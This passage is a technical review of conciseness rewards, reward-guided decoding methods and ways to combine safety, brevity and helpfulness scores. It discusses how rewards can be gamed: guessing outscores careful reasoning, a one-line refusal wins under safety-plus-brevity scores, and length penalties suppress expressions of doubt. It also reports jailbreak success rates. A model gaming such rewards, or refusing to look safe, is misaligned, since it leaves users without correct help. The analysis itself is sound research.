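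The Kimi reward shows why this can happen even when correctness is part of the reward. A correct answer earns 1 point plus a length score, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer earns only the length score, and only when that score is negative. Suppose the longest answer reasons carefully and is right 90% of the time, while the shortest is a quick guess that is right 30% of the time. If the length score has a weight of 1, the long answer earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. The guess earns more, 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, even though it is wrong 70% of the time.

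The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to count conciseness only when the answer is correct:

reward = correct × (1 + α × conciseness × (s + d)).

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, "conciseness" is the trained scorer's output, and α is a weight. The term s shrinks as training goes on, and d is larger for problems that the model usually solves, so there is less pressure to answer hard problems briefly. With α = 1 and s + d = 2, a correct guess with a conciseness of 1 earns 3 points, and a correct long answer with a conciseness of 0.3 earns 1.6. The averages are now 0.90 for guessing and 1.44 for reasoning, so reasoning scores higher. But if guesses were right 60% of the time, guessing would average 1.80 and score higher again. The gate makes it harder to gain reward from short, wrong answers, but it still allows some accuracy to be traded for brevity.

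On MATH-500, the gated reward made Qwen's answers 26% shorter and lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points. Its average accuracy over five test sets rose from 39.3% to 42.5%, but much of the gain came from AMC-23, which has only 40 problems. When the researchers replaced the gate with an ordinary weighted sum, the correctness reward on validation problems dropped by 9.8%. They didn't test a gated token count, so it is hard to tell how much the trained scorer contributed beyond the gate.

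### How heavier weights affect accuracy

Accuracy can fall suddenly as the weight on conciseness increases. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (Abbas, Malik and colleagues, 2026), another training study, shows this on medical questions. It fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 examples of medical reasoning, with an added term in the training objective that raises the probability of the end-of-text token at every position after the 64th.

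| Weight on conciseness | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy on medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256.0 | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 69.7 | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 66.2 | 31.9% |
| 1.00 | 65.2 | 4.6% |

The gain at the lightest weight is weak evidence that brevity improves accuracy. A difference of 3.2 points on 1,000 questions could be chance, and the researchers trained each version only once. The 256-token limit also put the baseline at a disadvantage. In the printed example, the baseline reached the limit before naming a diagnosis, and a shorter answer can score better simply because it reaches its conclusion.

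The losses at the heavier weights are too large to explain this way. The exam questions are multiple choice, so 4.6% is far below what guessing would give, and the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. According to Abbas and colleagues, most responses at the highest weight were one or two tokens long. A developer who tracked only the mean length in the table would have missed this collapse. The mean hardly changes between the three weights, probably because the researchers measured length on a different set of questions.

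Accuracy can also suffer when answers become only slightly shorter. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the per-token penalty described above, running each setting four times. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer, but didn't change on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The model's average rating of its own certainty rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and these ratings predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take up tokens.

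A decoder that prefers short answers might also choose flattering ones more often. In the same paper, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. However, the training runs showed no significant change in flattery.

*DLER* (2025), from Nvidia, attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor reinforcement learning rather than to the length penalty. Its own penalty is about the crudest possible, cutting answers off at a fixed length. Its remedies include a different way of normalising rewards and a better choice of training problems. *Shorter but not Worse*, by Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), uses no length penalty at all. They kept moderately easy problems in the training data, which developers often discard, and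 the model's solutions became nearly half as long with no loss of accuracy on a competition test. At least some of what reasoning models write is therefore unnecessary.

This disagreement affects how far the training results apply to decoding. A decoder doesn't update weights, so it avoids any damage from unstable training, but not damage from the reward itself. In the Kimi example, guessing gets a higher reward than reasoning however well the optimisation works, so a decoder using the same reward would favour guessing too.

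### The same penalty during decoding

No published experiment seems to have steered a fixed base model token by token with a conciseness score and measured the effect on accuracy. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general method of ranking candidate texts by log-probability minus λ times a penalty, and lists length as one possible penalty.

The closest decoding evidence comes from Best-of-N studies that aimed to remove length bias from reward models rather than to reward conciseness. Fein and colleagues located the direction in each reward model's hidden state that separates padded answers from unpadded ones, removed it, and used the corrected models to choose among 64 answers per question. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Lamparth and colleagues tested an earlier correction, which estimates how reward varies with length across all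 prompts and subtracts the trend. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of open-ended requests. But Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them reward was more strongly linked to length than before the correction. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

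To apply a per-token penalty, the decoder subtracts a constant c from the log-probability of every token except the end-of-text token, because penalizing all tokens equally would have no effect. This multiplies the odds of stopping by exp(c) at every step. Suppose the base model has a 0.1% chance of stopping at any point mid-sentence, a 10% chance after its first full sentence, and an 80% chance once it has covered everything.

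| Position | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token in mid-sentence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| After the first full sentence | 10% | 23% | 69% |
| After the complete answer | 80% | 92% | 99% |

A penalty of 1 mostly makes the decoder somewhat more likely to stop after one sentence. With a penalty of 3, about a third of answers break off before the end of a 20-token first sentence, and most of the rest stop right after it. The penalty has the least effect where stopping is appropriate, because the base model was already likely to stop there.

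This penalty also can't improve the wording. It applies equally to every token except the end-of-text token, so the relative probabilities of those tokens don't change. The conciseness scorer in the wine-stain example made "Blot" more likely than "Certainly", but a per-token penalty would only end the answer sooner. Applying the penalty after a set number of tokens, as Abbas and colleagues do in training, would protect short answers but not long ones that need their length. Best-of-N offers some protection too, because it can't return a ten-token answer unless the base model has written one.

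A decoder can't directly use the gate that helped Wang and colleagues either. During training, they could check each answer against a known solution, but a new user's question doesn't come with one. The decoder would need another model to estimate whether the answer is correct, and that estimate is also a proxy that can be wrong.

Penalising one token at a time also underestimates how much text stopping avoids. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of stopping at every token, so its answers average 50 tokens, and the penalty is 0.02 per token. The ideal tilt over whole answers would cut the average to about 25 tokens. The token-by-token rule would cut it only to 49, because it compares stopping with writing one more token, when continuing means writing about 50 more on average. To match the ideal tilt, the decoder has to estimate how much text would follow each candidate token. That estimate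 would also let it favour openings that lead to shorter answers.

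## How can a judge of finished answers guide an unfinished one?

To favour short answers, a decoder has to predict how much text will follow each candidate token. Judging safety also depends on text that hasn't been written yet. Suppose someone asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner, and the answer so far reads "Some people mix bleach with ammonia". A safety classifier could reasonably flag this. But if the answer continues "which gives off a toxic gas, so never try it", the finished text is safe and useful. An answer that begins "Start with a cup of bleach and slowly add" looks harmless, but the next word could be "water" or "ammonia".

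Most scorers are trained on complete answers, so their training doesn't prepare them to score partial ones. The decoder needs a value function, which gives the expected final score for a partial answer. Suppose the base model would turn an opening into a warning 95% of the time and into a dangerous recipe the other 5%. If the warning scores 1 for safety and the recipe scores 0, the opening's expected safety is 0.95, even if its words look alarming. The Stream guard comes close to estimating this value, because the Qwen team labelled its training data by checking how several models continued each partial answer.

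The most direct way to estimate the value is to finish the answer. A 2024 method called Transfer-Q has the base model continue the text from each of ten candidate tokens, scores the results and keeps the best candidate. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested it with continuations of only 20 tokens to save time, but each token of the answer still required about 200 tokens of trial text, and writing 128 tokens took 131 seconds. Most researchers have looked for methods that need less computation.

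### Scoring partial answers with a full-answer model

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the simplest approach and applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. At each step, the decoder appends each of the k most likely tokens to the partial answer and runs the reward model on each result. It uses that reward, with a weight w, as the score in the token-by-token tilt. It then either picks the candidate with the highest tilted probability or samples one in proportion to those probabilities. With k = 10, each new token takes one pass through the base model and ten through the reward model. On a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, this made answers take 1.9 times as long to generate.

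With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ARGS earned an average reward 19.6% higher than a decoder that always took the most probable token, but Khanov and colleagues measured this with the same reward model that had steered ARGS. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the other decoder's for 64% of 300 prompts. As the researchers raised w, putting more weight on reward, the average reward eventually started to fall. They suspect that a high weight favours immediate gains at the expense of the whole answer.

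*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid et al., 2024) proved that partial scores can be meaningless even when a reward model is perfect on complete answers. Bradley-Terry training compares only complete answers, so it doesn't constrain the scores of partial ones. In the paper's extreme example, a reward model gives every partial answer a zero and every complete answer its proper score. This model fits the training data perfectly, but a decoder using it would get no guidance until the last token.

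Real reward models do only slightly better than that. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They cut both answers to the same length and checked whether the opening of the preferred answer got the higher score. It did for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

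Some of this error is unavoidable, because five tokens often give no hint of how an answer will turn out. The researchers also used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to judge the openings, and at 5 tokens their preferences matched the final ranking less than 45% of the time. A low score for the reward models therefore shows that choosing whatever opening looks best is an unreliable way to get a good answer, but it doesn't prove that the models are bad at judging partial text.

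### Passing the label down to every opening

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on partial answers as well. It cuts the two answers in each human comparison after the first token, the second token and so on, and treats every opening of the preferred answer as preferred. The reward model effectively learns how often a given opening belongs to the preferred answer.

The inherited label is sometimes wrong. If two answers share their first 20 words before one gives a recipe and the other a warning, the same words count as good in one and bad in the other. A large dataset will average this out, but the average depends on which answers it contains. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example where the average is misleading. Opening P leads to the best answer and also to two bad ones, while opening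 Q leads to a middling answer. The dataset contains three comparisons: the best answer beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the bad ones. P therefore wins only one of its three comparisons with Q, so PARGS scores P 0.69 lower and steers the decoder away from the only opening that leads to the best answer.

SP-PRM, the method in *From Outcomes to Processes*, also cuts pairs of answers at random points and gives each opening the label of its full answer. It then keeps only the pairs in which a reference reward model, trained on complete answers, scores the better answer's opening higher. Pairs with a clear gap between the reference model's scores get more weight. Without this filter, the scorer led the decoder to write a recipe for scrambled eggs that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." With it, the better answer's opening scored higher in about 65% of pairs at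 50 tokens, still a modest improvement.

A useful scorer can't fully meet the ideal behind SP-PRM, which Xie, Xu and colleagues call score consistency. If one complete answer scores at least as high as another, this ideal requires each of its openings to score at least as high as the other's corresponding opening. In the example above, the best answer starts with P and outranks the middling one, which starts with Q, so P must score at least as high as Q. But the middling answer outranks the bad ones, which also start with P, so Q must score at least as high as P. The two openings must therefore tie, and the scorer can't help the decoder choose between them.

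### Predicting how the answer will end

A scorer can learn to predict the final score instead of comparing openings. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains a small GPT-2 model on texts with known scores to predict the final score after every token.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, show how to make such predictions estimate the value function. They give two ways to train what they call a prefix scorer. Both minimise the squared difference between the scorer's output V and a target, but they use different targets:

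CD-FUDGE target = score of the finished answer

CD-Q target = sum over next tokens of (base probability × V(partial answer with that token)).

Once an answer has ended, the CD-Q target is simply its actual score.

CD-FUDGE uses the training method of FUDGE, the 2021 attribute classifier, on answers sampled from the base model. Suppose 74% of the answers that start with a certain opening are safe. Each training answer has only one ending, so the target for that opening is 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, and the scorer has to learn the average. CD-Q computes the average in the target itself. If there are two possible next tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the scorer currently gives the resulting openings 0.9 and 0.1, the target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This target is less noisy, and the training answers can come from any source. But it is only as good as the scorer's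 current estimates, which have to become accurate near the ends of answers before they can become accurate near the beginnings.

The decoder can use a prefix scorer on each token or on blocks of tokens. In the token method, it applies the tilt at each step with V as the score. In the block method, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the decoder keeps the one with the highest V, and the process repeats from there. If a block is long enough to hold the whole answer, the block method becomes Best-of-N.

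Mudgal and colleagues (2023) tested dialogue safety in the first version of their paper. They trained one reward model on safety comparisons to guide the decoders and a second, larger one to judge the results. Steering token by token improved safety only a little over the baselines. Choosing among blocks of 32 tokens improved it substantially, but choosing among complete answers worked better than both.

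One likely reason is that the prefix scorers are weak. On 500 pairs of complete answers, the guiding reward model agreed with the human label 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the prefix scorer trained with the FUDGE target and 59% for the one trained with the other target. Over-optimisation may be another reason, because the gains from token-by-token steering looked more reasonable when measured with the guiding reward model but didn't carry over consistently to the independent one. The 2024 version tests helpfulness and harmlessness together, with a large language model as the judge, and again finds that blocks work better than tokens and complete answers work best.

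The experiment on response length avoids these problems because software can count tokens exactly. It rewarded longer answers using log(T / 1024), where T is the number of tokens, so each doubling of length added 0.69. With CD-Q, choosing among 6 blocks at a time produced about the same length and KL divergence as Best-of-50.

Six candidates per block can be enough because the effect of selection accumulates from block to block, whereas Best-of-N selects only once. For Best-of-50, the KL divergence is at most log 50 − 49/50, or about 2.9. With six candidates, each block can add at most log 6 − 5/6, or about 0.96, so an answer of three blocks can also reach about 2.9.

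Mudgal and colleagues used a negative length reward in only one experiment, to stop answers from growing while they selected for helpfulness and harmlessness. This limited length, but the answers won fewer comparisons. The length experiments therefore show that a prefix scorer can predict and control length, but not that shorter answers stay good. A length scorer with its sign reversed would still forecast how much text remains, which a simple per-token penalty does not do. It might also not need retraining for each base model, since prefix scorers trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model also worked on larger ones, where block-by-block selection did about as well as Best-of-N.

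### Should an opening get credit for its average ending or its best one?

A value function depends on what the base model would write next, and Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue that it shouldn't. In their example, opening A leads to an answer with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6, with equal probability, while opening B always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled Decoding gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 4, so it favours B even though only A leads to the best answer. Their own method, FaRMA, trains the scorer so that

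V(partial answer) = the highest V(partial answer with one more token).

An opening is then worth as much as the best answer that can follow it.

The ideal tilt over whole answers lies between these two rules. Its probability for a token is the sum of the tilted probabilities of all the answers that continue with that token. This equals the token's base probability times the average of exp(w × final score), up to a constant. The score to use in a token-by-token tilt is therefore

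(1/w) × log(average of exp(w × final score)),

where the average is over the base model's continuations. It is close to the average score when w is small and close to the best score when w is large.

| How the opening is scored | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ending (Controlled Decoding) | 0 | 4 |
| Ideal tilt, w = 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Ideal tilt, w = 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Best ending (FaRMA) | 6 | 4 |

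If the base model is equally likely to start with A or B, the ideal tilt with a weight of 1 picks A 79% of the time, while Controlled Decoding picks it 2% of the time. After picking A, either decoder would almost certainly steer towards the good ending. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, which penalises divergence one token at a time, is more restrictive than the one for whole answers.

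For safety, though, there is a good case for the average. Opening A is only worth choosing if the decoder later avoids the ending with a reward of −6. If the scorer fails to prevent that ending more than one time in six, A does worse on average than B. Crediting every opening with its best ending assumes the scorer won't make such mistakes, but current safety classifiers aren't accurate enough to support that assumption. Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding also relies on predictions of how an answer will end.

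FaRMA also makes reward-guided decoding faster. Its scorer reads the partial answer once and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of candidates. For summarising Reddit posts, Rashid and colleagues report an average of 2.99 seconds per text, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided decoding.

### A reward for each token

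GenARM also scores the whole vocabulary at once, but it builds the reward out of token scores from the start. It uses a second language model, and the reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to the answer's tokens. Training adjusts the second model so that the preferred answer in each human comparison has the higher sum. The decoder then multiplies the two models' probabilities:

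steered probability ∝ base probability × (second model's probability)^(1/β).

Each new token takes one pass through each model.

This design constrains the scores of partial text, which ordinary reward models leave free and therefore unreliable. The second model's probabilities must add up to one at every step, so once the differences between the scores of all complete answers are fixed, the score of every token is fixed too. Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express the preferences of any ordinary reward model. Their proof concerns the distribution over whole answers, but the decoder renormalises at each token, so its output only approximates the ideal tilt.

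The researchers trained one of these models on harmlessness comparisons and showed its scores for two answers about dealing with people who disagree with you. The model gives high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". A list of nice and nasty words would score them the same way, so the example doesn't show that the model predicts how an answer will end.

The comparison with ARGS is better evidence. On 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answer 65% of the time and ARGS's 26%. Xu and colleagues also found that ARGS often produced gibberish as answers got longer. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, slightly less than the 7.7 seconds ARGS took. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could also improve the answers of a base model ten times its size.

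### How much to write between checks

Developers who have only a full-answer scorer can let the base model write more before each check. Longer pieces of text are easier to judge, and the scorer runs less often, but rejecting a longer piece wastes more computation. The table from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this trade-off for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Calls are counted per answer, and CARDS is the paper's own method.

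| Method | Text between checks | Base model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | One token | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | A segment | 833 | 39 | 76 |
| Best-of-20 | The whole answer | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARGS. Its 5,120 calls come from scoring 40 candidates for each of 128 tokens. But Khanov and colleagues found that 10 candidates worked almost as well, which would take 1,280 calls.

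CARDS ends a segment just before a token the base model is uncertain about, or after a maximum length such as 32 tokens. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is minus the sum of p × log p over the vocabulary, where p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero if one token is certain, 0.69 if two are equally likely, and 3.0 if 20 are. The idea is that entropy is usually lower in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one.

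An ordinary reward model then scores the answer up to the end of the segment. If the reward is at or above a threshold, the decoder keeps the segment. If it is below, the decoder keeps the segment with probability

exp((reward − threshold) / β)

and otherwise has the base model write another. The threshold rises in a straight line as the answer grows, because longer partial answers tend to get higher rewards. Suppose it starts at 2 and should reach 8 after 128 tokens. Halfway through, it is 5. With β = 0.5, a segment that brings the reward to 4.5 has a 37% chance of staying, and one that brings it to 3 has a 2% chance.

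Li and colleagues checked whether a full-answer reward model can judge these segments well. The model's accuracy on them was closer to its accuracy on complete answers than its accuracy on fixed-length segments was. Their rewards also correlated more strongly with the rewards for the finished answers. These results support cutting text at natural boundaries, and a developer could try the same with a safety classifier.

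CARDS had a small effect on safety. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks on the LLaMA model succeeded 100% of the time without steering and 93% with CARDS. On a Mistral model, the rate fell from 71% to 63%. Like Best-of-N, CARDS can't help much when nearly everything the base model writes is harmful. The average reward on helpfulness prompts rose by 7.4 points for Mistral, but GPT-4's rating of the same answers rose by only 0.6, from 7.05 to 7.65.

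### Why published speeds disagree

Li and colleagues found that CARDS was about three times as fast as ARGS. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, which shares an author with the CARDS paper, found that CARDS was a little over twice as fast on HH-RLHF prompts. But in Xu and colleagues' test, CARDS took 87 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while ARGS took less than 8.

The software probably explains much of the difference. ARGS took over two minutes per answer in the first two tests, so Xu and colleagues must have run it far more efficiently, perhaps by scoring the candidates in parallel. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* shows that reusing earlier computation also matters. A scorer that rates 20 candidates at each step of a 100-token answer processes about 100,000 tokens if it rereads the answer for each candidate. A scorer that reads strictly from left to right can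 store its earlier results and process only the new token for each candidate, or 2,000 tokens in total. The speed of CARDS also depends on its settings, because a higher target reward means more rejected segments. Developers should therefore time these methods on their own systems before choosing one.

### Inserting a token where the model is uncertain

The decoders described so far mostly choose among continuations that the base model is fairly likely to write. Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), from June 2026, can insert a token that the base model would almost never pick. Like CARDS, it measures the entropy of the next token, but it treats high entropy as a sign that the answer could go wrong at that point.

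GGRO chooses the token using the gradient of the reward, which measures how the reward would respond to a small change in the text. A single backward pass through the reward model roughly estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the reward if it stood in this position. GGRO inserts the token with the highest estimate, and the base model continues until it is uncertain again. GGRO repeats this several times, updating the inserted token each time, and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

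*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* compares GGRO with earlier decoders under an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful answer. The partial answer already looks harmful, as in the bleach example, and the decoder has to find a safe way to finish it. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The refusal column covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated helpfulness. Chunk-level beam search keeps the highest-scoring chunks of text at each step. The times are for 100 helpfulness prompts, with answers of up to 150 tokens.

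| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 212 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 1.6% | 8.39 | 327 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 8.41 | 92 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 201 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 252 |

GGRO blocked the most attacks, and the gradient seems to be responsible. When the researchers drew the candidate segments from the base model instead, the success rate of attacks rose from 26% to 38%. Raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 also increased the success rate from 26% to 38%, while inserted tokens fell from 9.7% to 6.3% of the text. The researchers ran these threshold tests on 100 prompts from the attack set, so if they also used the tests to choose the threshold, the main result may be slightly too good. GGRO's advantage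 nearly disappeared with a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, where 59.4% of attacks succeeded against GGRO and 60.5% against CARDS.

GGRO was much slower than CARDS on short answers but faster on long reasoning problems, where the researchers used a higher threshold and therefore inserted fewer tokens. It took 367 minutes on 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, compared with 528 for CARDS and 1,455 for ARGS.

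ARGS has done poorly in most of these later comparisons. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, it lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 61.5% to 55.0%, while Best-of-16 raised it to 70.5%. Replacing the full-answer reward model with SP-PRM's raised ARGS to 61.0%, which suggests that bad scores for partial answers caused most of the drop. Every steered decoder in the table above used the same full-answer reward model, so the table probably understates how well token-by-token steering can work with a suitable scorer. When Xu and colleagues compared GenARM directly with CARDS, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers 55% of the time and CARDS's 40%.

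## How are safety, conciseness and helpfulness scores combined?

The decoders in the previous section mostly followed a single score. A decoder that has to balance safety, brevity and helpfulness needs a rule for turning several scores into one ranking. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

combined score = w₁ × safety + w₂ × conciseness + w₃ × helpfulness.

The weighted sum then replaces the single score in the tilt or in Best-of-N. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a set-up in which one reward model per objective scores the partial answer at every token, and the user supplies the weights. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so tilting by the sum is the same as applying a separate tilt for each objective. GenARM, for example, can multiply the base model's probabilities by those of several reward models, each raised to a power that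 depends on its weight. *UniARM* (2026) contrasts this with PARM, which trains one reward model and blends the objectives inside its parameters.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks whether they can mix two cleaning products, and the base model has written three answers. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Answer | Safety | Conciseness | Helpfulness | Average | Sum after standardising |
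|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and complete | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| B: a one-line refusal | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| C: short, but missing a warning | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.52 |

If the decoder uses only safety and conciseness, B beats A at every weighting because it scores higher on both. B leads by 0.02 on safety alone, and adding conciseness at equal weight increases its lead to 0.86. Short refusals can exploit this combination by scoring well on both without being helpful.

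When all three scores have equal weight, C scores highest. If safety and conciseness each have a weight of 1, the refusal scores highest until the helpfulness weight reaches about 0.43. C is a poor choice, though, because it leaves out the warning, which may be what the person most needs to know. A is the only answer that gives both the information and the warning, and it scores highest with weights of, for example, 0.4 for safety, 0.1 for conciseness and 0.5 for helpfulness.

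A developer can also remove the refusal's advantage by multiplying conciseness by helpfulness, much like the correctness gate Wang and colleagues used in training. B's conciseness then counts for 0.09 instead of 0.94, and B comes last by a wide margin.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

The averages in the table give each score a weight of one third, but safety has almost no effect on the result. All three answers score between 0.90 and 0.99 for safety, while their conciseness and helpfulness scores differ by 0.8 or more.

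To make this precise, write each score as

score = mean + spread × z,

where the mean and the spread (the standard deviation) are taken over the candidates in the batch, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a candidate is above the mean. The weighted sum becomes

sum of (weight × spread × z) + sum of (weight × mean).

The second part is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A scorer's influence is therefore its weight times its spread. In the example, the three weights are equal, but the spreads are 0.039 for safety, 0.36 for conciseness and 0.34 for helpfulness, so safety has about 5% of the influence instead of a third.

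The spread depends partly on the choice of units. If the developer replaces the safety probabilities with log-odds, they become 3.48, 4.60 and 2.20. B then has the highest unweighted sum at 5.64, ahead of A at 4.48 and C at 3.67, even though the classifier's predictions are the same. Karmakar and colleagues point out that scorers trained separately have no common scale, so a developer can't assume that equal weights have any particular meaning.

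Standardising each score within the batch, by replacing it with its z-score, gives every scorer exactly the influence that its weight indicates, but the refusal still wins in the example. Standardising stretches the small safety differences so much that the gap of 0.07 between A and C counts for slightly more than the gap of 0.60 in helpfulness between C and B. If all the candidates are safe, differences this small may be mostly noise, yet standardising gives them the full weight assigned to safety. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 1.25 makes A the winner, but a developer would have to know to make that change.

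Standardising also makes the choice between two answers depend on the other answers in the batch. Suppose the base model writes a fourth answer, D, which gives instructions for a dangerous mixture and scores 0.05 for safety, 0.60 for conciseness and 0.60 for helpfulness. D cannot win, but it widens the spread of the safety scores about tenfold. The safety differences between the other three answers then have little effect on their combined scores, so C wins with 1.41, while B drops to 0.13. One way to avoid this is to measure each scorer's spread once, on a large and varied sample of answers, and divide by that fixed number.

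### Swiss-Knife

Swiss-Knife, Karmakar and colleagues' system with interchangeable scorers, provides the most thorough test of standardised scores in decoding. Its scorers cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but not conciseness.

At each step, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters proposes seven continuations. Three adapters then score each continuation. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights that shifts a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model towards one objective. The score is the average difference between each token's log-probability under the adapted model and under the unadapted one. The decoder standardises the scores within the batch and adds them up, using the chosen weight for each objective.

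Instead of taking the continuation with the highest sum, Swiss-Knife compares continuations in pairs. The chance that one beats another is

Φ((score₁ − score₂) / √(u₁² + u₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and u is an estimate of how uncertain each score is. If one score is higher by 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the higher-scoring continuation has a 92% chance. If both uncertainties are 2, it has only a 64% chance. Half of each score in these comparisons comes from fluency, meaning how likely the 3-billion-parameter model found the text. After five rounds of comparisons, each continuation has a rating like a chess player's, and the decoder draws the winner at random, favouring those with high ratings and high scores.

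Karmakar and colleagues argue that comparing pairs cancels any constant that a scorer adds to every candidate, but taking the maximum cancels it too. One of their examples is a scorer that overrates refusals, and that error doesn't cancel when only some of the candidates are refusals. Their argument about near-ties is better. If a decoder always takes the top candidate, a tiny error can change its choice between two nearly tied candidates. With a random draw, the same error only shifts the probabilities slightly. An ordinary tilt with a moderate weight also has this advantage, so the advantage comes more from the randomness than from the pairwise comparisons.

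The researchers tested seven settings of the weights on 120 prompts. A larger Qwen model judged the answers for quality, safety and honesty. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is low if any one is low. The Rewarded Soups method averages the adapters' weights instead of their scores.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
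| 7-billion-parameter model, unsteered | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Swiss-Knife was the only method to beat the unsteered model. It also refused slightly fewer prompts, 27.5% compared with 29.9%. Most of its advantage was in quality, and it was a little less safe.

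However, different models wrote the answers in the first two rows. Swiss-Knife chooses among continuations by the 3-billion-parameter model, which had been trained to follow instructions. The unsteered answers come from the 7-billion-parameter model, which Swiss-Knife uses only for scoring. The results don't include unsteered answers from the smaller model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the scorers.

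The way the scores changed with the weights gives more reason for doubt. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, the lowest of the seven settings, while two of the mixed settings reached 0.694. The correlation between an objective's weight and its score was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. Swiss-Knife's balanced score varied by 0.028 across the seven settings, slightly less than the 0.030 for the unsteered model, which does not use the weights.

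The final draw may explain some of this. Swiss-Knife divides the combined rating and score by a temperature of 8 before converting them into probabilities. With the published settings, a continuation that is one standard deviation above average on both is only about 1.4 times as likely to be selected as an average one. Half of each comparison also depends on fluency, whatever the weights are.

Standardising made a large difference. On half of the prompts, turning it off lowered the balanced score from 0.741 to 0.524. (These figures appear to be averages of each answer's balanced score, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Honesty fell most, from 0.66 to 0.41, while quality fell from 0.79 to 0.60 and safety hardly changed. This fits the rule that a scorer's influence is its weight times its spread. The typical spread was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008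 for honesty, so equal weights should give them about 52%, 39% and 9% of the influence.

But Karmakar and colleagues turned off every normalising step at once, including the one that puts the tournament ratings and the scores on the same scale before the final draw. Without that step, the ratings outweighed the scores by a factor of more than 500. They acknowledge that the test shows normalisation is necessary but doesn't separate the effect of this step from that of the others.

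The uncertainty estimates contributed little. In a separate test on 125 harmlessness prompts, shuffling them among the candidates made almost no difference. The estimates measure how concentrated an adapter's next-token predictions are, which is only weakly related to how wrong its score is.

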